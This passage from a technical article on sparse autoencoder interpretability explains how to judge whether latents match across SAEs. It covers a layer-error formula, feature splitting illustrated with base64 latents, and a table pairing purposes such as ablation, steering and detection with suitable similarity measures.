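
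### Same effect, different inputs

The same next token can follow many different contexts. A latent that responds to "Dr" and another that responds to "etc" may both promote a full stop. Their logit weights could be almost identical even though they never activate together. If they also had the same direction and strength, then c = r = 1 and ρ = 0, giving a layer error of 2. Ablating one in place of the other would be worse than doing nothing, because it would leave the intended contribution untouched and remove a different one.

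Feature splitting can also produce this pattern. In one of the one-layer transformers, an SAE with 512 latents had a single latent for base64 text, while an SAE with 4,096 latents had three. Two were the latents for letters and digits described earlier, and the third was for base64 strings that encode ordinary text, such as "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. All three promote plausible base64 tokens, so a comparison of effects alone could match the smaller SAE's single latent with any of them.

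Such latents look alike when amplified on a neutral prompt but not when ablated on ordinary text, so running both tests reveals the pattern.

We can test whether splitting is responsible by adding up the activations of the narrower latents and comparing the total with the broad latent's activations. In the base64 example, the three narrower latents together seem to cover the broad latent's inputs. The "Dr" latent would fail this test because no group of latents for other titles would cover the inputs of the "etc" latent. If a group passed, we would be justified in transferring an explanation to the group, but not to any one latent in it.

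### Choosing a measure for the task

The formula for layer error also helps us decide which differences matter for a particular use. A detector uses only a latent's activation, so the decoder direction doesn't affect it. If the match is always active on the same inputs but twice as strongly, then r = 2 and the layer error is 1. The pair would fail the ablation test badly, but the detector would work perfectly once we doubled its alarm threshold. We should judge the new detector by how many cases it misses and how many false alarms it raises at that threshold, especially on rare inputs. The activation cosine is only a rough summary of these errors.

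An explanation of what activates a latent also doesn't depend on the latent's strength, and it can remain accurate across larger differences between latents than an ablation result can. Li tried to test this by naming each latent after the type of object that accounted for at least half of its activation. More than nine in ten latents had no such type, so too few had names for a proper test. But among the pairs that failed the ablation test and had names for both latents, the names agreed in 29 of 30 cases. Because the sample is small and the names broad, this is only a hint that explanations may carry over when ablation results don't.

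Some explanations describe a latent's effect instead of its inputs, and these need a separate check. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses an input score and an output score. The input score measures whether the latent is more active on texts that should activate it than on neutral texts. The output score measures how well the explanation describes text that the model generates with the latent amplified. Applying both tests to the matching latent would show which parts of an old explanation still hold.

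The effect of ablating a latent depends on when and how strongly it is active, so all three terms of the layer error matter. Steering, by contrast, usually adds a direction at a strength the researcher chooses. If we use the same strength for both latents, their activations don't affect the comparison, and the relative squared difference at the layer is 2(1 − c). A decoder cosine of 0.875 is then enough to meet the tolerance of 0.25, even if the latents normally activate on different inputs. We still have to check the effect on the output, because the later layers may respond differently to the two directions.

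Counting shared features is harder because there is no single task to decide how close a match must be. Li's data give quite different answers for the same latents:

| Criterion | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7 | 20% | 52% | 79% |
| Pairs that pass the ablation test | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Latents whose matches pass in all four other SAEs | 8% | 33% | 58% |

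The answer for DINOv2 layer 6 could be 20% or 8%, depending on the criterion. Li recommends reporting both the share of pairs that pass the ablation test and the share with a high decoder cosine. The table below lists the most useful measure for each purpose and what to check before relying on it.

| Purpose | Main measure | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer an explanation of what activates a feature | Activation similarity | Whether the explanation predicts the match's activations on new inputs |
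| Transfer an explanation of what a feature does | Output similarity, by amplification | Whether the explanation describes the output when the match is amplified |
| Transfer an ablation | Output similarity, by ablation | The output that the edited network's users rely on; layer error is a cheap first screen |
| Transfer a steering direction | Output similarity, by amplification | The sign of the cosine, after alignment if the networks differ |
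| Transfer a detector | Activation similarity | Missed cases and false alarms at the chosen threshold, including on rare inputs |
| Count features shared by SAEs on one layer | Decoder cosine and activation similarity, at several thresholds | Share of pairs that pass an ablation test |
| Count features shared by separate networks | Activation similarity, at several thresholds | A chance baseline, and output similarity for a sample of pairs |
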